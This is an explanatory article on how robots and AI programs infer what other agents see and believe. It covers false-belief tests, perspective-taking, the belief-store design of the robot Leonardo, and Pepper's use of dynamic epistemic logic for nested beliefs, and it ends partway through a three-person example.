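# How robots and AI agents infer what another agent sees and believes

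## What it means to work out what another agent sees and believes

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who studied chimpanzees, called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and because inferring them makes it possible to predict behaviour. Robots and AI programs need at least part of this ability when they work with or against others. A robot that hands tools to a mechanic has to know which tools the mechanic can see, and a program that plays hide-and-seek has to know what the seeker has missed.

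The best-known test of the ability is a short story about two girls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The person taking the test must say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and still thinks the marble is there. The philosopher Daniel Dennett sketched the logic of such a test in 1978, in a comment on Premack and Woodruff's chimpanzees. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned it into an experiment with children in 1983. Two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith made it simple enough for children with autism. Bloom and German (2000) describe this Sally-Anne version as the standard one.

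The child who answers the question is the observer. In an artificial system, the observer is a robot or a program. Sally is the target, the agent whose view and beliefs the observer infers. Her belief about the marble is a false belief because it does not match the world. Suppose a boy who has never seen the marble walks in. He has no belief about where it is, true or false, which is called ignorance. The observer should therefore predict that Sally will go to the basket, but that the boy may try either container.

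Beliefs also come in orders. Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket is first-order, a belief about the world. If Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, Anne's belief is second-order, a belief about someone else's belief. The nesting can continue, but Premack and Woodruff put the human limit at about four steps, after which people become uncomfortable.

### What the target can see, and how it looks

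Most beliefs in stories like this one come from seeing, so the observer must first work out what the target sees. Psychologists call this skill visual perspective-taking and, following the developmental psychologist John Flavell, divide it into two levels.

A robot and a woman face each other across a table. A cereal box stands in the middle, with a cup close behind it on the robot's side. Beside the box, in plain view of both, lies a card with the digit 6 on it, upright for the robot. Level 1 perspective-taking means working out whether the woman can see an object. She can see the card but not the cup, because the box blocks her view, and the robot can work this out just by checking whether anything stands between her eyes and each object. Level 2 means working out how an object looks from where she is. The card shows a 9 from her chair, and to work that out the robot has to reconstruct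 the scene from her side.

Children reach the levels in that order. *Perspective-Taking and its Foundation in Joint Attention* (Moll and Meltzoff, 2011) describes a 1974 experiment in which an adult held up a card with a dog on one side and a cat on the other. Most children aged two and a half or older could say which animal they saw and which the adult saw, which is a level 1 ability. Moll and Meltzoff divide level 2 into two stages. By about three, a child can recognise how something looks to another person, but the child doesn't understand until about four and a half that one object can look two ways at once, depending on the viewpoint. Children start to pass false-belief tests at about the same age, and both achievements involve incompatible descriptions of a single thing.

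Following the Sally-Anne story takes only level 1, because the observer just has to work out whether Sally saw the marble being moved. Other false beliefs require level 2. For example, if the woman at the table thinks the card is a 9, an observer that checks only whether she can see the card will miss her mistake.

### The problem in notation

Let wₜ be the state of the world at time t, oₜ what the target perceives of it, and bₜ what the target then believes. The target's belief is its earlier belief, updated by its own observation:

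bₜ = U(bₜ₋₁, oₜ)

U stands for whatever the target does to revise a belief. The observer has no access to bₜ or oₜ. It has to estimate the observation, from what it knows about the world and about the target's position and gaze, and run the same update on the estimates (marked with a hat):

b̂ₜ = U(b̂ₜ₋₁, ôₜ)

For Sally the steps run as follows.

| Event | Where the marble is | What Sally perceives | What Sally believes |
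|---|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the marble away | basket | the marble going into the basket | basket |
| Sally leaves | basket | nothing in the room | basket |
| Anne moves the marble | box | nothing in the room | basket |
| Sally returns | box | two closed containers | basket |

In the third row, the world changes but the agent observes nothing, so the update keeps the old belief, which is now false. Written as probabilities for basket and box, Sally's belief stays at (1, 0) while the truth becomes (0, 1). The ignorant boy's belief is something like (½, ½).

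The notation also shows three ways an observer can go wrong. It may misjudge what the target saw, start from the wrong b̂₀ (for instance, because it arrived after the target did), or use the wrong U. For example, a real Sally who stays away for a week may become less sure that things are where she left them, since she knows that people tidy up. The underlying problem is partial observability, meaning that an agent perceives only part of the state of the world. It gives the target false beliefs and also limits the observer, which may have missed something that the target saw.

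### Two routes to a belief

The table follows the first route, forward inference, in which the observer estimates the target's beliefs from what the target has been able to perceive. The observer needs a running record of events, a way to tell which of them the target perceived, and an assumption about how perception becomes belief. The record has to cover more than sight, because people also believe what others tell them. Forward inference works before the target does anything, so a robot that uses it can warn Sally at the door.

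Inverse inference works back from what the target does to the beliefs and goals behind it. Premack and Woodruff tested this kind of inference in Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her four short films of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach. After each film she chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the same problem. Premack and Woodruff thought she understood what the man wanted and assumed that he knew how to get it. They conceded that the experiment could not settle this, because Sarah might have completed a familiar sequence or picked what she would have done herself.

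Inverse inference needs a set of candidate beliefs and goals, and a model of how the target acts on each of them. It can work for an observer that arrived late and does not know what the target saw. It is difficult because an action depends on two unknowns, what the target believes and what it wants. Leslie (2000) points out that predicting where Sally will look takes both her desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. An observer who sees her reach into the basket cannot tell whether she thinks the marble is there or wants something else from it. Further actions narrow the choice, and applying Bayes' rule to actions is one systematic way to weigh the candidates. However, the evidence arrives only once the target has begun to act, which may be too late to help. Inverse inference combines well with forward inference, which estimates which beliefs were likely beforehand. The observer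 can then correct that estimate using the target's behaviour.

### Why a false belief is harder than a gap

An observer can represent a target's ignorance simply by marking some facts in its own picture of the world as unknown to the target. This does not work for a false belief, because the target believes something that the observer's picture excludes. The observer has to hold two incompatible versions of one fact, such as the marble being in the box and the marble being in the basket, and remember which version is its own and which is the target's.

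Children find this harder too. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, they usually understand that seeing leads to knowing before they understand, at around four or five, that someone can be wrong. In Wimmer and Perner's study, according to the abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of two stories, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds. When the middle group made an error, they had forgotten the original location in only about a fifth of cases, so forgetting explains few of their errors.

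A second difficulty is keeping one's own knowledge out of the estimate of what another agent sees or believes. Adults have trouble with this even when they only have to judge what someone sees. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* (Fan and He, 2024) describes an experiment in which people looked at a picture of a room with dots on its walls and a human figure in the middle. They were slower and less accurate at saying how many dots the figure could see when they could see dots that the figure could not. Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff (2013) built a task to measure the same bias in judgements about beliefs. They replaced the two containers with a sandbox, so that an answer could fall anywhere between where the character last saw the object and where it now lay. The size of the bias is the distance, in centimetres, that the answer shifts towards the object's true location.

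The third difficulty is time. While Sally is away, the observer keeps learning about the room, but it must keep what it learns out of its model of her beliefs. That model should change only in response to what she perceives. A program can do this with a belief store, an explicit record of what one agent believes. A trained neural network has to learn some equivalent, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will.

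### Why a right answer can mislead

An observer can answer the Sally-Anne question correctly without working out what Sally believes, by following the rule that people look for a thing where they last saw it. This rule involves seeing and searching but not beliefs. Buttelmann (2014) lists it among the objections that Perner and others raised against studies of infants, and notes that it applies mainly to stories in which an object changes place. Povinelli and Vonk (2003) argue more generally about apes in *Chimpanzee minds* that concepts of mental states add no explanatory power for an animal that has already learned the regularities of behaviour.

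An observer could also answer correctly by following a cruder rule. It might always name the original place, or it might assume that anyone who was away will look in the wrong place, which must be the basket when there are only two containers. With a third container, the second rule would no longer give a single answer. To distinguish such rules from belief tracking, experimenters change the story so that they lead to different answers. The table shows each rule's answer to the question of where Sally will look.

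| Version of the story | Correct answer | "In the original place" | "She was away, so she will go wrong" | "Where she last saw it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| True belief: Sally stays and watches the move | box | basket (wrong) | box | box |
| Window: Sally leaves, but watches the move from outside | box | basket (wrong) | basket (wrong) | box |
| Transparent box: Sally looks at it on her return | box | basket (wrong) | basket (wrong) | box |
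| Testimony: Anne phones to tell Sally, who believes her | box | basket (wrong) | basket (wrong) | basket (wrong) |

The true-belief version is the most common control. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) uses it throughout a set of test stories for language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. Each of the 12 stories has 16 versions, and the main character watches the object being moved in only half of them. The versions also vary which place the text mentions first, which it mentions last, and whether it states or implies the character's belief, so that a model cannot score well by repeating the most recent place name. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same stories, reports 83% accuracy for humans on the false-belief versions.

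Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tested the transparent and testimony versions on GPT-3.5, a language model that had passed the standard story. In his versions, John leaves a cat in one container and Mark moves it to another. The model gave a 94% probability that John thought the cat was in the old place even when the containers were see-through, and 97% when Mark phoned John about the move. It also answered that Mark, who had moved the cat himself, thought it was in the old place.

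A failure on such a version needs to be interpreted as carefully as a pass. To answer correctly when the container is transparent, a model has to infer that the contents are visible, that the character looks at them, and that looking is enough to recognise them. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) spelled out these steps in a related task about a mislabelled container. When the text added that the character looks at the container and recognises what is inside, correct answers rose from about 20% to between 54% and 90%. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in inferring what the character perceives, which comes before inferring what the character believes.

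Once children pass the false-belief story, many begin to fail the true-belief one, and they recover only at about eight to ten. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, describe two explanations. One is that the children never reasoned about beliefs and only followed the rule that someone who has lost sight of the scene will go wrong. In many true-belief stories the character watches the move, then leaves and returns, so the rule predicts a mistake. The other is that the question is so trivial that children look for a catch in it. In the most telling condition, one character had a true belief and another had a false one. A child who always named the real location would be right only about the first character, and a child who followed the rule would be right only about the second. The children did well on both. William Fabricius, who holds the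 first view, replied that the older children accounted for the high average. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answer that among children who had passed a separate false-belief test, every age group got at least 75% right. They acknowledge that this analysis was exploratory, and that children who understand beliefs may still use the simpler rule at times.

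Two laboratory experiments closely resemble the window version. In *Do 18-month-olds really attribute mental states to others?*, Senju, Southgate and colleagues (2011) let infants wear a blindfold that was either opaque or secretly see-through, then showed them an actor in a blindfold that looked the same. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues did the same for apes with a cloth screen. All the apes watched the same film, so any difference had to come from what they had learned about the cloth. Apes that knew the screen as opaque looked longer at the box where the actor would wrongly expect the object, and the others showed no such preference. The effect appeared in looking times (p = 0.033) but not in where the apes looked first. This is better evidence that apes work out what an actor can see than that they represent what he believes,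 since an ape that knew whether he could see through the cloth could still apply the last-seen rule.

The last column of the table shows that, among the altered stories, that rule fails only on the phone call, where the belief does not come from seeing. The rule also fails when the question is about something other than a search. Wimmer and Perner continued their stories so that the character, still wrong about where the object was, wanted either to deceive a rival about its location or to tell a friend the truth. A rule about where people search does not predict what the character will say. The observer has to work out that the character will unintentionally send the rival to the object's real location and the friend to the empty one. Children who had answered the search question correctly got this right 85% of the time.

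## Leonardo: a separate record of beliefs for each person

Engineers first programmed by hand each step a robot takes to infer another agent's beliefs from sensor data. Leonardo, a humanoid robot at the MIT Media Lab, is the most complete early example. It keeps one record of its own beliefs and a separate record for each person in front of it. *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009) describes how Leonardo works and compares its behaviour with that of people on the same tasks.

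### Earlier robots

Brian Scassellati's robot Cog, also at MIT, had a torso, a head, two arms and four cameras. *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot* describes his plan to build Cog's social abilities in roughly the order infants acquire them, an order he took from two psychologists. Alan Leslie proposes separate mental modules for physical objects, agents that pursue goals and agents that hold beliefs. In Simon Baron-Cohen's model, detectors for self-propelled motion and for eyes feed a mechanism for shared attention, which leads to one for beliefs.

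By 2000 Scassellati had completed only the first steps. Cog picked out patches of skin colour and movement and compared each with a template of 16 regions whose relative brightness is typical of a face. It then turned its eyes towards the likely face and took a close-up image of the person's eye. Scassellati was still working on how to tell where that eye was looking, and on how to distinguish living things from objects by the way they move. Cog did not yet represent beliefs. Scassellati's 2001 thesis set out an architecture linking these perceptual skills to higher ones.

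At the US Naval Research Laboratory, Gregory Trafton, Alan Schultz and their colleagues began by analysing about 4,000 utterances from tapes of two astronauts and a ground controller rehearsing an assembly task in a NASA water tank. Schultz (2007) reports in *Using Computational Cognitive Models to Improve Human-Robot Interaction* that the astronauts changed their frame of reference in about every second utterance. About a quarter of the time, they had to take someone else's perspective or make someone else take theirs. A robot on such a team might hear "Pass me the wrench" when it can see two wrenches and the astronaut can see only one. People in that position tend to pass the wrench that the speaker can see.

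Trafton, Cassimatis and colleagues (2005), in *Enabling effective human-robot interaction using perspective-taking in robots*, built a robot that solves problems of this kind. It uses Polyscheme, a cognitive architecture (a general-purpose reasoning program modelled on human thought) that can reason about a situation by simulating it. People seem to want this behaviour. In *Perspective-Taking With Robots* (2005), people who gave a robot an ambiguous request preferred it either to ask what they meant or to take their perspective. But the wrench problem needs only level 1 perspective-taking, applied to the present moment. The robot can solve it without a record of what the astronaut saw earlier, so it never has to represent a false belief.

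Trafton, Schultz and colleagues found in *Children and robots learning to play hide and seek* that a player can manage the game without considering what the seeker will see, although a good hider has to. They filmed the daughter of one of the researchers, aged three and a half, in fifteen games. She could not reliably name the left and right hands of a person facing her, and in the first game she "hid" by closing her eyes. After a hint not to hide in the open, she began to hide inside rooms and under furniture, which she did in 12 of the 15 games. She almost never hid behind things, which would have required some idea of the seeker's line of sight. In the last game she hid under a glass coffee table. Two years later she hid behind things in 7 games out of 10.

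The researchers modelled the younger child in ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition, and ran the model on a wheeled robot. The robot learned from feedback which kinds of places were good for hiding. When seeking, it searched the places where it would have hidden. The researchers built the model to show that a child can learn the game without being able to take another person's visual perspective. Breazeal and colleagues nevertheless list the robot among those that take another agent's visual perspective. Gray and Breazeal (2014) later described it correctly, as learning hide-and-seek without perspective-taking.

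### The same code on different input

Leonardo's designers followed simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by running their own mental processes on the other person's situation. In a robot, this means using the same code in two modes. The first mode produces the robot's own beliefs and actions. The second takes the person's situation as input and estimates what the person believes or intends. Kennedy, Bugajska and colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory used the same principle, which they called "like-me" simulation, to identify another person's left or right hand and to simulate a teammate.

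The processing starts with raw observations. Suppose a camera in Leonardo's eye detects a red, a green and a blue button, and an overhead camera detects two lights, one at the red button's position and one at the blue button's. Small classifiers, called percepts, examine each of the five observations. One extracts location, one extracts colour, one recognises button shapes and one recognises lights. Each returns a match value m and a confidence value c, both between 0 and 1, and sometimes a further value such as coordinates. The robot keeps the results for which m × c passes a threshold, typically 0.5.

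The belief system then groups these results into objects. It measures the distance between candidate objects as a weighted sum, which can include how far apart they are in space and how much their features differ. It merges the closest pair and repeats this until no pair is closer than a set limit. The five observations become three objects: a lit red button, an unlit green one, and a lit blue one. A rule about shape can keep a hand separate from the button it is touching, even though they are in the same place. Breazeal and colleagues call each object record a belief. A belief includes a history of what the robot has perceived about the object, so it remains when the object goes out of sight, until the system discards it as stale.

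To estimate what a person believes, the robot runs this code again on a filtered set of observations:

O′ = {P(o) : o ∈ O, V(o) = 1}

O contains everything the robot has just observed. V(o) is 1 if the person can see the thing observed and 0 if not. To determine this, the robot calculates a cone of vision from the person's position and orientation, and excludes anything outside the cone or behind an obstacle the robot can detect. P converts an observation from the robot's coordinates to the person's, so an object on the robot's left may be on the right of someone sitting opposite. The result, O′, goes into the robot's belief store for that person, where the same code merges it with what is already there.

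In the equation b̂ₜ = U(b̂ₜ₋₁, ôₜ), O′ corresponds to the estimated observation ôₜ, and the update U is the robot's own belief code. V is a test of level 1 perspective-taking. P partly achieves level 2, because it gives the scene's layout from the person's viewpoint.

Breazeal and colleagues illustrate the effect with two snacks in two boxes. The table follows their example, with the boxes labelled A and B. For comparison, it also includes a simpler design in which the robot keeps a single store and tags each object as visible to the person or not.

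| Event | Robot's store | Person's store | Single store with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person and the robot both see the snacks | cookies in A, chips in B, boxes open | cookies in A, chips in B, boxes open | cookies in A (visible), chips in B (visible) |
| While the person is away, someone swaps the snacks and closes the boxes | cookies in B, chips in A, boxes closed | cookies in A, chips in B, boxes open | cookies in B (not visible), chips in A (not visible) |
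| The person returns | cookies in B, chips in A, boxes closed | cookies in A, chips in B, boxes closed | cookies in B (not visible), chips in A (not visible) |

When the person returns, the closed lids pass the filter and enter the person's store. Nothing about the snacks passes it, so the store keeps their old positions, which are now wrong. The tags in the last column are accurate, but a robot could conclude from them only that the person can't see the cookies, not that the person thinks they are in box A. A designer could add a tag for where the person last saw each object, but a full set of such tags would amount to a second store.

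The filter should also handle the versions of the Sally-Anne story in which Sally watches through a window or returns to a transparent box, as long as the robot correctly judges what she can see through. It would fail on the version with the phone call, because the robot adds only what a person can see to its record of that person's beliefs.

### Finding the goal behind a mistaken action

Someone who reaches for the wrong box gives misleading evidence about what they want. After the swap, box A contains chips, so a robot that relied on its own beliefs would conclude that a person opening box A wanted chips, and would offer the wrong snack.

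Leonardo first recognises the person's action. It converts the person's posture into positions of its own joints, using a mapping it learns in a short game where the person imitates its poses. It then compares the person's movement with the movements it can make and picks the best match, such as a reach.

What the robot knows about tasks is stored in schemas. Each schema links the conditions for an action, the action itself and the expected result, much like the operators in classical AI planning. The result of one schema can be a condition of the next, so that unlocking a box makes it possible to open it, and opening it makes it possible to take what is inside. When the robot pursues a goal of its own, it works down from the goal to the steps required. When it interprets a person, it works up from the observed step. In one of Breazeal and colleagues' examples, a person returns after the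 swap and reaches for the lock on box A:

1. The robot searches the person's store for a suitable object near the person's hand and finds the lock.
2. The store places the lock within 20 centimetres of box A, so the robot takes it to be the lock of that box.
3. In the person's store, box A contains cookies. The robot concludes that the person wants the cookies.
4. The robot looks for matching cookies in its own store and finds them in box B.
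5. It works back down the schemas from that goal, now using its own beliefs, and finds something helpful to do, such as unlocking box B.

Leonardo first estimates the person's belief through forward inference, so it needs inverse inference only to estimate their desire.

The method works only when there is a single possible next step. If the person believed that both snacks were in box A, the robot could infer that they wanted the box open, but not which snack they wanted. Leonardo infers one goal and attaches no probability to it. Breazeal and colleagues write that more complex settings will require several hypotheses about the goal, each with a probability, as in Bayesian models.

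The robot also assumes that people do things the way it would. Breazeal and colleagues cite Pollack's 1990 criticism that programs that infer people's plans assume the observer and the actor know the same recipes for action. Pollack also criticised these programs for ignoring the actor's beliefs. Leonardo tracks those beliefs, but it still assumes shared recipes. It can't recognise a goal that is missing from its own schemas, which its designers wrote for the helping tasks.

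### Helping someone who is mistaken

Breazeal and colleagues turned the false-belief story into a set of practical tasks. The helper sits opposite an actor who works for the experimenters. The actor is trying to get a snack out of a box, and the helper has to work out which snack. All the boxes are opaque, and the experimenter seals them with combination locks except where the table lists padlocks.

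| Task | What happens | What the actor wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The helper and the actor watch cookies go into box A and chips into box B. The actor tries to open B. | chips, in B |
| 2 | The actor leaves, and the experimenter swaps the snacks. The actor returns and tries to open A. | cookies, now in B |
| 3 | A and B have padlocks. The key to A lies in plain view, and the key to B is inside a third box, C. The experimenter swaps the snacks while the actor is away. The actor returns and tries to open C. | chips, now in A |
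| 4a | There are two actors, and only the first is away during the swap. The first returns and tries to open A. | cookies, now in B |
| 4b | The second actor, who saw the swap and then left, returns and also tries to open A. | chips, now in A |

Twenty participants from MIT, aged 18 to 65, did all the tasks in random order. They had a packet of each snack on a stool beside them, out of the actor's view, and could use one per task. They could hand it over or gesture, but not speak. The actor spent 30 to 45 seconds on the combination locks, which gave the participants time to think.

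Leonardo can't pick up a packet. In one condition, the experimenters gave it a control panel that opened either of two small boxes near the actor, each containing one of the snacks. In the other condition, it had no panel and could only point. The table shows how many people responded in each way and what the robot did without the panel.

| Task | Right snack | Helpful gesture only | Wrong snack | Nothing, or something else | Leonardo without the panel |
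|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 2 | no action |
| 2 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 0 | pointed to the right box |
| 3 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 | pointed to the key in plain view |
| 4a | 14 | 3 | 0 | 3 | pointed to the right box |
| 4b | 13 | 1 | 4 | 2 | no action |

With the panel, Leonardo offered the right snack in all five cases. Without it, the robot did nothing in tasks 1 and 4b, where the actor was already at the right box and needed no directions.

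The people did less well than Breazeal and colleagues had expected. In task 2, the basic false-belief task, 14 gave the correct snack and 3 the wrong one. Those three offered the snack that was really in the box, as someone who ignored the actor's belief would. However, two people also gave the wrong snack in task 1, and the most wrong snacks came in task 4b, although the actor was right in both tasks. Some participants said they had trouble remembering where the snacks were and what each actor believed. The tasks therefore measure memory as well as reasoning about beliefs, and with only 20 people, the differences between tasks are too small to separate the two.

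The two halves of task 4 are the most informative about the robot. Both actors reach for the same box, but they want different snacks. A helper that looked only at what was in the box would fail with the first actor, and one that assumed anyone who had left the room was mistaken would fail with the second. Leonardo passed both because it kept a separate record for each actor, essentially of where that person last saw things. It needed only the rule that people look for a thing where they last saw it, but it applied the rule in reverse to work out what a person was looking for, and then acted on the answer.

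These results do not show that Leonardo is better than people at such tasks. Breazeal and colleagues report a single behaviour for each task and condition, not a success rate over repeated trials. They also programmed the robot to help and told it that the actor wanted a snack, whereas the human participants had to keep track of everything themselves.

### Learning from a teacher with a blocked view

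A second set of experiments used the belief stores for learning. A teacher demonstrates a task with pegs and square blocks that have holes in them, putting a peg in every hole she can see. One blue block stands behind a barrier, where the learner can see it but the teacher can't, and its hole stays empty. The learner has to decide whether the rule is "fill all the holes" or "fill all except the blue one". The second rule fits everything the learner saw, but the teacher could hardly have meant to make an exception for a block she didn't know about.

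Leonardo runs two copies of its learning program, one on its own store and one on the teacher's. Each copy compares the scene before and after the demonstration, lists the rules that fit the change, and chooses between them with a form of Bayes' rule:

P(h | D) ∝ P(D | h) P(h)

h is a candidate rule and D is the set of demonstrations. P(D | h) is the share of the demonstrations that fit the rule. P(h) is a starting preference for rules that apply to broad classes of objects and describe them in detail. If the two copies produce different rules, the robot adopts the one from the teacher's store. The hidden blue block isn't in that store, so its empty hole can't count as evidence against the rule "fill every hole".

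Three further tasks tested other kinds of perspective. In one, the teacher put beads on some of the blocks on her own side of the table and ignored the learner's blocks. Her choices fit a simple rule about colour if the learner considered only her blocks, but a more complicated rule about shape was needed if the learner considered all the blocks. The other two tasks involve level 2 perspective-taking. The teacher built a row of shapes or the word "LiT", facing herself, and asked for "the same thing". The learner could turn the figure round, so that the word read correctly from the learner's side, or copy it as it looked from that side.

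Breazeal and colleagues gave the tasks to 41 people. Twenty sat opposite a live teacher, and 21 saw still images of the same demonstrations on a screen, with no teacher present.

| Task | Took the teacher's perspective: live teacher | Took the teacher's perspective: images | Main alternative: live teacher | Main alternative: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden blue block | 6 of 20 | 1 of 21 | 1 | 12 |
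| Teacher's own blocks | 16 of 20 | 7 of 21 | 0 | 12 |
| Row of shapes | 12 of 20 | 0 of 21 | 8 | 21 |
| The word "LiT" | 14 of 20 | 0 of 21 | 6 | 21 |

The real Leonardo lacked the dexterity for these tasks, so a simulated version learned them from a person who moved virtual blocks with a mouse. When it used its record of the teacher's beliefs, it learned to fill all the holes, to go by colour, and to turn the figures round. With perspective-taking switched off, it learned to leave out the blue block, to go by shape, and to copy the figures as they looked from its own side. Each rule it learned was also the most popular one among people in the matching condition. The designers had finished the learning program before they ran the human study, so they could not have adjusted it to fit the results.

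The agreement is weakest for the hidden block. The most popular rule with a live teacher was to fill all the holes, but only 6 of the 20 people chose it. Thirteen followed some other rule, often one based on the number or arrangement of the blocks, which the robot could not represent. The people with a live teacher also watched her work and then showed the rule with real blocks, while the other group saw only finished arrangements and picked their answer from a set of pictures. The differences between the groups are statistically significant in all four tasks, but the teacher's viewpoint may not account for all of them.

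### What Leonardo depended on

In the helping tasks, ten motion-capture cameras tracked the actors and objects with millimetre accuracy. The actors wore headbands and gloves with reflective markers, and each object carried its own pattern of markers, so Leonardo did not have to recognise people or snacks from ordinary video. The belief stores depend heavily on such data. If the robot misjudged which way an actor was facing during the swap, it would record the swap in the wrong stores or omit it from the right ones. V is either 0 or 1, so the robot would have no record that it had been unsure. Later systems have tried to track the beliefs of people in a home using cameras alone.

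Even with perfect tracking, the filter counts everything inside the person's cone of vision as noticed, although people often overlook things in plain view. The person's store also runs on the same code as the robot's, so it has the robot's memory. Human memory can be much less reliable, as it was for the participants who lost track of the snacks. In *ACT-R/E*, Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory describe a robot that instead uses a model of human thinking to predict what a person will do, including that the person may forget something and need a reminder.

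Leonardo's stores contain only first-order beliefs, such as where the cookies are and whether a box is closed. In task 4, the second actor sees the swap and knows that the first actor is out of the room, so the second can expect the first to go to the wrong box. Leonardo records what each actor believes about the snacks, but not what the second believes about the first. It would need that second-order belief to predict whether the second actor will warn the first. Researchers have used logic to track beliefs of this kind with another robot, Pepper.

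## Pepper: using logic to track beliefs about beliefs

Lasse Dissing and Thomas Bolander at the Technical University of Denmark programmed Pepper, a humanoid robot made by SoftBank Robotics, to watch people move coloured cubes between lidded boxes. The robot can then say where one person thinks the red cube is, and where that person thinks another believes it is. In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2020), they write that to their knowledge no earlier robot had passed a false-belief task of second or higher order.

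Pepper has a single structure for everyone's beliefs, with no limit on how deeply beliefs about beliefs can be nested. With separate belief stores, as in Leonardo, a designer would have to put stores inside stores and fix the depth in advance. A's store would need a section for what A thinks B believes, and that section would need another for what A thinks B thinks C believes. Pepper's structure comes from dynamic epistemic logic, a logic of knowledge and belief with rules for how actions change them. Baltag, Moss and Solecki set out its standard form in 1998, and *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a quasi-standard for problems of this kind.

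### Possible worlds

A possible world is a complete description of how things might be. For Pepper, it lists which cube is in which box and who can see whom. Pepper marks one world as the actual one and connects the worlds with arrows, each belonging to a person. An arrow for Sally from world w to world v means that if w were the actual world, Sally would consider v possible. Logicians call the set of Sally's arrows her accessibility relation.

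A person believes whatever is true in all the worlds that their arrows lead to. If Rᵢ is the set of arrows of person i, and Bel(i, φ) means "i believes φ", then:

Bel(i, φ) is true in w exactly when φ is true in every v with (w, v) ∈ Rᵢ

Suppose the cube is in box 2. If Sally's only arrow from the actual world leads to a world where the cube is in box 1, she has a false belief. If she has two arrows, one to a box 1 world and one to a box 2 world, she is unsure which box it is in. If her only arrow loops back to the actual world, her belief is true.

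The robot works out a belief about a belief by following one arrow after another. Anne believes that Sally believes the cube is in box 1 if every path along an arrow for Anne and then an arrow for Sally ends in a world where the cube is in box 1. To answer a third-order question, the robot follows paths of three arrows through the same diagram.

### Who saw it happen

In the standard form of the logic, a designer describes each action together with who notices it. *Seeing is Believing* (Bolander, 2014) shows the problem with writing the Sally-Anne story this way. Because the description of Anne's move includes Sally's absence, it gives Sally a false belief even if she never leaves the room.

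To address this, Bolander added statements of the form "i sees j" to the worlds, meaning that i is watching what j does. Each statement is an atom, a basic fact that is either true or false in a world, like "the cube is in box 1". The description of Anne's move no longer has to mention Sally, because the robot can look up whether "Sally sees Anne" is true. This is a coarse kind of level 1 perspective-taking because it concerns people rather than objects, so whoever sees Anne is assumed to see everything she does. It also keeps the descriptions short, since each needs only two alternatives (the action happened, or nothing did), whereas the standard form needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 for n people, which is 513 for ten.

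Pepper updates its diagram after every action:

1. It makes two copies of every world. Copy 1 represents nothing having happened and stays as it was.
2. It applies the effects of the action to copy 2, for example by deleting "the cube is in box 1". The action really happened, so the actual world is now in copy 2.
3. It redraws the arrows. If person j had an arrow from w to v before the action, j now has these:

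   - (w, 1) → (v, 1)
   - (w, 2) → (v, 2), if j observed the action
   - (w, 2) → (v, 1), if j did not

4. It drops every world that no path from the actual world can reach, since such worlds can't affect any answer.

The observers of an action are the person who performs it and everyone who sees that person. If the action changes who sees whom, anyone whose own view changes is also an observer. Everyone else has arrows into the copy where nothing happened, so they keep their old beliefs.

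### Sally and Anne, state by state

In Dissing and Bolander's version, a red cube replaces the marble, and boxes 1 and 2 replace the basket and the box. Each move takes two actions, because the person picks up the cube and then puts it down.

| Action | Actual world | Sally's arrow leads to | Anne's arrow leads to | Worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | cube in no box | actual world | actual world | 1 |
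| Sally puts the cube in box 1 | cube in box 1 | actual world | actual world | 1 |
| Sally leaves | cube in box 1 | actual world | actual world | 1 |
| Anne takes the cube out | cube in no box | old world, cube in box 1 | actual world | 2 |
| Anne puts the cube in box 2 | cube in box 2 | old world, cube in box 1 | actual world | 2 |

Everyone observes the first two actions, so no arrow leads into copy 1 and the robot drops it. The diagram first grows when Anne takes the cube out. In copy 1 the cube is still in box 1, and in copy 2 it is in no box. Anne observes her own action, so her arrow stays in copy 2. "Sally sees Anne" became false when Sally left, so Sally's arrow leads to copy 1.

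The last action turns the two worlds into four, but only two remain reachable. From the actual world, Sally's arrow leads to the old world with the cube in box 1, so she falsely believes the cube is there. Anne's arrow followed by Sally's ends in the same old world, so Anne knows that Sally is wrong. In the old world, both women's arrows lead back to that same world. Sally's arrow followed by Anne's therefore also ends with the cube in box 1, which means Sally thinks that Anne still believes the cube is there.

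### Two people who are right about the cube and wrong about each other

Dissing and Bolander designed a harder task for three people. At the start, A, B and C are in the room and know that the cube is in box 1.

| Actions | Cube | A believes | B believes | A thinks B believes | B thinks A believes | Worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A leaves | box 1 | box 1 | box 1 | box 1 | box 1 | 1 |
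| 2–3: B moves the cube, watched by C | box 2 | box 1 | box 2 | box 1 | box 1 | 2 |
| 4: B leaves | box 2 | box 1 | box 2 | box 1 | box 1 | 2 |
| 5–6: C moves the cube back | box 1 | box 1 | box 2 | box 1 | box 1 | 3 |
| 7: A returns | box 1 | box 1 | box 2 | box 1 | box 1 | 3 |
| 8–9: A moves the cube, watched by C | box 2 | box 2 | box 2 | box 1 | box 1 | 4 |
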